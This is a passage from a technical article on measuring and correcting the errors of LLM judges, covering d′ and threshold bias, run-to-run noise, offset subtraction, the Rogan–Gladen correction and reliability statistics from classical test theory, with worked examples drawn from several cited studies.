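A shifted threshold cannot make d′ negative, because it leaves the order of the texts unchanged. At the extreme, the model would give every text the same answer. Independent run noise cannot do it either, since it only pulls d′ towards zero. Chance can produce a negative d′ in a small sample, but the Gemma and Qwen models scored below zero on the chats under all three prompts that Laubrock tried. Mislabelled texts are also unlikely to be the cause, because Laubrock traced every message to its source, and people in a separate experiment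 told the AI chats from the human ones with an AUROC of 0.82.

A judge that applies the same rule to every dataset can do better than chance on one and worse than chance on another, if the feature it treats as a sign of AI is more common in human texts in one of them. Laubrock scored how formal the texts were, using features such as word length. A randomly chosen AI text was more formal than a human one 40% of the time in the chats, 39% in the newspaper segments and 70% in the textbook summaries. A judge that always treated formality as a sign of AI would have a d′ of −0.36, −0.40 and +0.74 on the three corpora, without changing its rule or threshold. In the chats, most of the post-trained models did tend to classify texts as AI when they had longer words and were harder to read, although this correlation doesn't prove that these features caused their answers.

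A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Laubrock trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts labelled "human" or "AI". The labels were correct for some copies and random for others.

| Test texts | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other news from the same sources | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
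| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Learning from correctly labelled news made the model much better on news and textbooks but worse than chance on chats. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same kind of news also ranked the chats the wrong way round, with a d′ of −0.53. The reversal therefore comes from the texts, and any judge that learned from the news could make the same mistake. The experiment used only one base model and does not show that the developers' own post-training caused errors in the same way.

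Probes of the models' internal activations separated AI from human texts well in all three corpora, so the information was available inside the models, but they did not use it properly in their answers. Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six models, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.56.

### How the prompt moves the threshold

The preferences in Laubrock's study varied much more than the answers. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model, training stage and corpus, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Accuracy would be misleading for such a model, because one that always answered "AI" would be right on 80% of the chats, 63% of the newspaper segments and 50% of the textbook summaries, which were the shares of AI texts.

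The order of the options could change which answer a model favoured. The OLMo 2 base model labelled 89% of the chats "AI" with one order and 0% with the other. Hu found a similar effect when swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag". Before the swap, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the immoral actions in the Ethics dataset and wrongly flagged 3% of the other actions. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

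Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts AI had written. An ideal observer would use this share as the prior probability that a text is by AI. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the prior odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1. This multiplies the odds for every text by 16, which adds ln 16, or about 2.77, to the log-odds.

The base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40, in the right direction but too little. After post-training, five of the six moved by 3.67 to 10.93, which was too far. Gemma 3 4B's shift also depended on the wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the human share first. Across both stages of training, changing the stated share moved c by an average of 1.19 and d′ by only 0.14. A comparison between datasets therefore needs the same prompt for each, including any statement about how common positives are.

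### Steady totals and changing answers

In the portrait study, Kim and colleagues gave each model four labelled examples before asking it to judge an image. They repeated the test five times with different examples, at temperature zero. Across the original test and the five repeats, the models' answers changed at least once on an average of 25.7% of the images.

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 Flash each had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points in balanced accuracy across the five repeats, although their answers changed on 29% and 32% of the images, respectively. The score can stay steady because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 198 answers are coin flips on each run and the rest never change. The number of right answers then has a standard deviation of √(60 × ¼), or about 3.9 images, which is 2 percentage points. A stable score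 is therefore of little use to someone who needs to know whether one particular portrait is real.

GPT-5.4's answers changed on 34.8% of images, only slightly more than Qwen3.5 Flash's, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Independent changes would seldom produce such a large spread, so many of its answers probably changed together, as they would if the examples moved its threshold or affected how well it discriminated. Each repeat also replaced a few of the judged portraits, which would add a little to the spread.

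Some of the changes were run-to-run variation. Kim and colleagues reran the original prompt on four models 15 days later and compared the results with the effect of new examples.

| Model | Answers that changed with the same prompt | Answers that changed with new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

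The examples account for most of the changes for Claude and Qwen, while noise accounts for most of them for the two GPT models. A provider may have updated its model during the 15 days, so the noise figures are upper estimates.

Strong models can also differ mainly in their thresholds. On the original test, Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41, compared with 3.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 2.33 for people in their twenties. But Claude's balanced accuracy was 88.6%, lower than GPT's 92.8%, because it labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. With neutral thresholds, their d′ values would give accuracies of about 96% for Claude and 94% for GPT. Claude's accuracy averaged 91.9% with the other five sets of examples, so its strong tendency to answer "AI" may partly reflect the original set.

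### Does the direction of error carry over?

Kotte tested Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion parameters, on six tasks with four prompts. Kotte describes Zephyr as having a "leniency bias", meaning it was reluctant to label tweets as harmful, and says the other two overcorrected and applied the label too freely. These descriptions can be checked against the values of c in the table, which are calculated from the published error rates for two tasks with a neutral prompt.

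| Model | Hate speech: missed, wrongly flagged | c | Offensive language: missed, wrongly flagged | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6%, 23.9% | +0.1 | 72.9%, 3.1% | +1.2 |
| Mistral | 5.1%, 60.4% | −0.9 | 31.2%, 16.5% | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5%, 53.3% | −0.8 | 26.3%, 18.1% | +0.1 |

Mistral and Qwen wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless tweets as hate speech. On the offensive language task, however, they missed offensive tweets at a higher rate than they wrongly flagged inoffensive ones. Their "overcorrection" on hate speech is therefore not a general tendency.

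The differences between the models were more consistent across the two tasks. Zephyr's c was 0.9 to 1.1 higher than the other models' on both. All three models became more conservative by similar amounts on offensive language, and every d′ was between 1.2 and 1.6. Because all three models shifted, the cause is probably the tweets, their labels or a shared understanding of "hate speech" that is broader than the dataset's.

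Rewording the prompt had less effect on the direction of the models' errors than changing the task. The true share of hate speech was 43.0%. Mistral and Qwen overestimated it under all four prompts, while Zephyr's estimates ranged from 36.6% to 47.0%. On tweets about abortion, all three models underestimated opposition under every prompt. The true share was 67.5%, and Mistral's estimates ranged from 37.1% to 53.9%. These models are small and weak by current standards, so their error rates should not be applied to newer ones.

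### Comparing the spread with sampling error

A model's offset would differ somewhat between datasets even if its behaviour were constant, because each dataset is only a sample of items. To find out whether the differences are larger than this, one can estimate the offset and its standard error on each dataset separately. For Hu's balanced collections, a convenient measure is the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate, FA − M. It is positive when a model flags too much and negative when it flags too little. With n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful items,

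standard error = √[FA(1 − FA)/n₀ + M(1 − M)/n₁]

This formula treats the items as independent. If several come from the same source, the standard error should be calculated by resampling whole sources, as Laubrock did with the newspaper articles and Kim and colleagues did with the people in the portraits. Otherwise, it will usually be too small, and ordinary sampling variation may look like a real difference.

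The table shows the test applied to Hu's seven collections. All figures are in percentage points, and the sampling error is the root-mean-square of the seven standard errors.

| Model | Average offset | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation between collections | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +77 | +47, +100 | 21 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | +30 | −16, +61 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +20 | −6, +34 | 13 | 5 |
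| Qwen2.5-32B | +10 | 0, +28 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11 | −35, +21 | 17 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −44 | −87, +20 | 40 | 5 |

For every model, the spread between collections is at least twice the sampling error. Subtracting the squared sampling error from the squared spread leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 40 for OLMo. Run-to-run variation does not explain this, because where Hu repeated the tests with three random seeds, neither error rate had a standard deviation above 1.2 points.

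Hu calls the direction of each model's error stable because leaving out any one collection never changed the sign of the model's average. But an average can keep its sign even when individual collections disagree. OLMo flagged too little on six collections and too much on Aegis, though Aegis's labels may partly explain the difference.

Anyone using a model on a new dataset needs to know how far its offset there might be from the average. If the new dataset resembles these seven and the offsets are roughly normal, a 95% prediction interval is the average plus or minus 2.6 standard deviations. For Gemma, that is from about −15 to +55. Only Llama's interval excludes zero, so users of the other five models would need new measurements to know even the direction of the error.

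The same problem arises when a judge scores the outputs of several language models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one set of labelled examples for all of them is justified only if the judge's error rates are effectively the same for each model. Even moderate differences can distort a single model's estimated accuracy, and they distort comparisons between models more severely.

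## What averaging corrects and what a labelled sample corrects

How much each correction helps can show what caused a judge's errors. If averaging repeated runs brings the scores much closer to the reference, run-to-run variation caused much of the error. If subtracting an average offset reduces the error more than averaging does, the judge's scale was shifted.

*Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (Lin, Jin and Min, 2026) provides data for this comparison. Music students at a Chinese university wrote 300 analyses of a movement from a Mozart piano sonata. Three teachers scored them for harmony, form, reasoning and terminology, and GPT-4o-mini later scored the same analyses. The reference score is the average of the teachers' totals, on a scale of 4 to 20.

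Lin and colleagues ran the model three times on every analysis with each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.9. The first prompt included scored examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the second supplied retrieved reference material, and the third had the model generate five evaluations and combine them into one score. The table gives root-mean-square errors in points, and its last column is calculated from their figures.

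| Prompt | Average offset | Error, one run | Error, median of three runs | Error after also subtracting the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored examples | −1.73 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.74 |
| Retrieved material | +1.79 | 2.82 | 2.70 | 2.03 |
| Five evaluations combined | −0.08 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.71 |

Taking the median reduced the error by at most 4%, because the scores hardly varied between runs. Subtracting the offset reduced it by 29% for the first prompt and 25% for the second. These figures use the offset calculated from all 300 analyses, but a small labelled sample would do nearly as well. With thirty teacher-scored analyses, the error for the first prompt would be about 1.77.

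Neither remedy helped the third prompt. It was the most repeatable of the three, with an intraclass correlation of 0.990 between runs, but it had the lowest correlation with the teachers' scores (0.545, compared with 0.795 for scored examples). It scored 44% of the analyses too high and 43% too low, so its average offset was close to zero. This is the pattern of Model C, whose errors differ from item to item and recur on every run.

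The same model was severe with one prompt and lenient with another, so the labelled sample has to be scored with the same prompt as the real data. Adding 1.73 points to the scores from the retrieval prompt would double their offset.

A labelled sample can do little to correct a judge that ranks answers poorly, as Tiwari's two small judges show. Their scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of only 0.28 and 0.40 points out of 100, so there was almost no run-to-run variation for averaging to remove. Even after averaging three runs, LLaMA's scores were wrong by 27.7 points on average and Qwen's by 18.6. Subtracting each judge's average offset would help, but the judges' scores correlate only weakly with the human scores, which limits the gain. The best straight-line correction would explain only 8% of the variance in the human scores for LLaMA and 12% for Qwen (the squared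 correlations), so the corrected scores would be hardly more accurate than giving every answer the average human score.

The judges did better on some topics than others. On factual knowledge, the squared correlations were 35% and 46%, while LLaMA's on mathematics was close to zero. These figures are rough because each topic had only 60 answers. Still, labels sorted by topic can show where a judge is worth correcting.

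Averaging over several models removes only the errors that the models do not share. Corsi and colleagues combined the marks from their three models, giving more weight to the more accurate models, but the combination was not measurably better than the best single model at any of the three universities.

### Correcting right-or-wrong verdicts

A judge that marks answers right or wrong is often used to estimate the share that are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, estimates this share with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge accepts. Let q₁ be the judge's rate of accepting correct answers and q₀ its rate of rejecting wrong ones. Papers on this method call q₁ "sensitivity", meaning a hit rate rather than the d′ of signal detection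 theory.

The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a chatbot's answers. On a labelled sample, it accepted 95% of the correct answers and rejected 60% of the wrong ones. The estimated share of correct answers is then (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.30/0.55, or about 54.5%. The raw 70% was more than 15 points too high because the judge accepts 40% of the wrong answers.

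The labelled sample is finite, so q₀ and q₁ are themselves uncertain. If the judge marked n answers, and people labelled m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.65. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 0.67 to 0.73. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term, so even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about nine points either way. More labels would narrow the interval further, especially labels for wrong answers, which contribute about three and a half times as much uncertainty as correct ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

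We can also estimate the share of correct answers from people's labels alone. If the same 200 labels came from a random sample of the chatbot's answers, the estimate would have a margin of error of about seven points, which is smaller than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues show that when q₀ and q₁ are equal, the corrected judge can be more precise only if both exceed about 85%. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

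The extra uncertainty can also make a ranking less accurate. In repeated trials, Lee and colleagues used a tenth of the Chatbot Arena labels to correct the win rates of six models. The correction raised the share of trials that ranked all six correctly from 0% to 37% with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, but lowered it from 86% to 46% with GPT-4.1.

### When the correction carries over

The estimate of 0.545 is right only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new dataset as on the labelled sample. If q₀ is 0.75 on the new dataset, the same acceptance rate implies (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.643. Labelling more of the old answers would narrow the interval around the wrong estimate without revealing the mistake.

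Lee and colleagues prove that the formula remains unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, provided both error rates stay the same. This holds exactly when the error rates are known, but estimating them from a small sample adds some bias. Subtracting an average offset is biased when the share of correct answers changes, because the offset changes with it.

The proof does not cover a dataset with harder items, or one on which the judge's threshold moves, because either change alters the error rates. In Hu's tests, for example, Mistral-7B flagged 80.5% of the Aegis sample, though only half of it was harmful. Correcting that figure with the model's error rates on BeaverTails, another dataset in the tests, gives an estimate that 146% of the sample was harmful.

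An impossible figure at least shows that something is wrong, but Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example in which the result looks plausible. Two judges assessed the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen.

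| Method | Gemma's lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Both models corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Each model corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human labels adjusted by the judge | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing Qwen's error rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. When two models share error rates, the formula divides the difference between their acceptance rates by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which was about 0.38 here. The misleading difference therefore became more than two and a half times as large. The method in the last row starts from people's labels for each model and gives the judge less weight the worse it is. It put the right model ahead but exaggerated the lead.

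Researchers sometimes have to use the correction when they can't check this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to count how often scientific reviewers made similar points. Its labelled sample contained no pairs of human reviewers, and the paper says it is plausible but untested that the error rates carry over to those pairs.

A few labels from the new dataset can be more useful than a correction from an old one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examines confidence calibration, which here means adjusting judges' stated probabilities for a different kind of task. Adjustments fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for adjustments fitted to another task. The two adjustments also had different mathematical forms, which may account for part of the gap.

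Corrections that use other features of the text can fail for a similar reason. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) combined three models' essay scores with essay length, fitted the combination on six topics and tested it on a seventh. It was the best method or tied for best on every topic except one about car-free cities, where length had a different relationship to the human scores.

### When q₀ + q₁ is close to 1

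If q₀ + q₁ equals 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its acceptance rate doesn't depend on the true share, and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is just above 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the estimate. For example, a judge with a q₁ of 0.95 and a q₀ of 0.10 accepts 90% of answers when all of them are wrong and 95% when all are right, so an error of one percentage point in p moves the estimate by 20 points.

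*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case from a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover a defect rate from zero flags. The judge model was only partly responsible. In a larger set of conversations, it often described such defects in its notes, but the check ignored its ratings and failed a conversation only for crashes and a few predefined errors. The check would have to use those ratings before any statistical correction could work.

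Too few labels can also produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of q₀ was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Whose scores the labels represent

Correcting a judge with labelled answers moves its scores towards those of whoever supplied the labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) used 100 labelled answers to reduce a judge's average offset from 0.71 points to at most 0.08. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so the result shows that the judge's scale can match another model's but doesn't establish whether it matches people's.

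Groups of people can also rate the same text differently. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each panel's average ratings were reliable, so random error by the crowdworkers does not explain the gap. A school or company therefore needs labels from the people whose standard it wants the judge to apply.

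### Reliability statistics that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so some evaluators use statistics from educational testing that need only one run and no reference scores. Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tests three of these statistics on answers whose correct scores are known in advance.

Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer stated a random selection of them, often with a sentence about something similar in place of a missing fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which facts each answer contained. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on individual facts were wrong.

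KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, measures how consistently the ten verdicts rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. An evaluator who required 0.7 would reject a perfect judge on Zhu's answers. KR-20 also does not depend on the pass mark, so it cannot show how many pass-or-fail decisions are wrong.

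The other two statistics depend on the pass mark, and both look like accuracies. The table compares them with the share of pass-or-fail decisions that the judge got right. A perfect judge would get 100% right at every pass mark.

| Facts needed to pass | Judge's decisions that were right | Φ(λ): judge, perfect judge | Livingston–Lewis: judge, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.88, 0.85 |
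| 5 | 92.8% | 0.60, 0.54 | 0.81, 0.78 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.76, 0.75 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.61, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.77 |

Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, and it falls as the pass mark approaches the average score. Someone who mistook it for accuracy would think about half the decisions at a pass mark of 6 were wrong, when 90% were right. They might then move the pass mark away from the average, which raises Φ(λ) without improving the judge.

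The Livingston–Lewis method treats the ten facts as a sample from a longer possible checklist. It estimates how often an answer's result matches the correct result on the full list. This helps in deciding whether a test is long enough, but the method counts the choice of facts as error, so even a perfect judge scores only 0.75 to 0.85. The real judge scored higher than the perfect one at three of the four pass marks.

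The known answers show the direction of the errors, which none of the three statistics does. The judge credited 10.4% of missing facts but overlooked only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its wrong decisions must have been passes that should have been fails. An answer with four of the ten facts is missing six. If the errors were independent, the judge would credit at least one of those six about 48% of the time, which would be enough to reach a pass mark of 5.

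The judge's totals were 0.46 facts too high on average, but subtracting 0.46 from every total would not correct them properly, because the excess depends on how many facts the answer contains. At an error rate of 10.4%, an answer with two facts would gain about 0.8 on average, and an answer with nine would gain about 0.1. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might help more than adjusting the totals.

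Zhu scored each answer only once, so the results don't show whether the same errors would recur. The results also exclude the 30 answers for which the judge's output was unusable. Counting those as wrong decisions lowers the accuracy at a pass mark of 5 from 92.8% to 79.5%.
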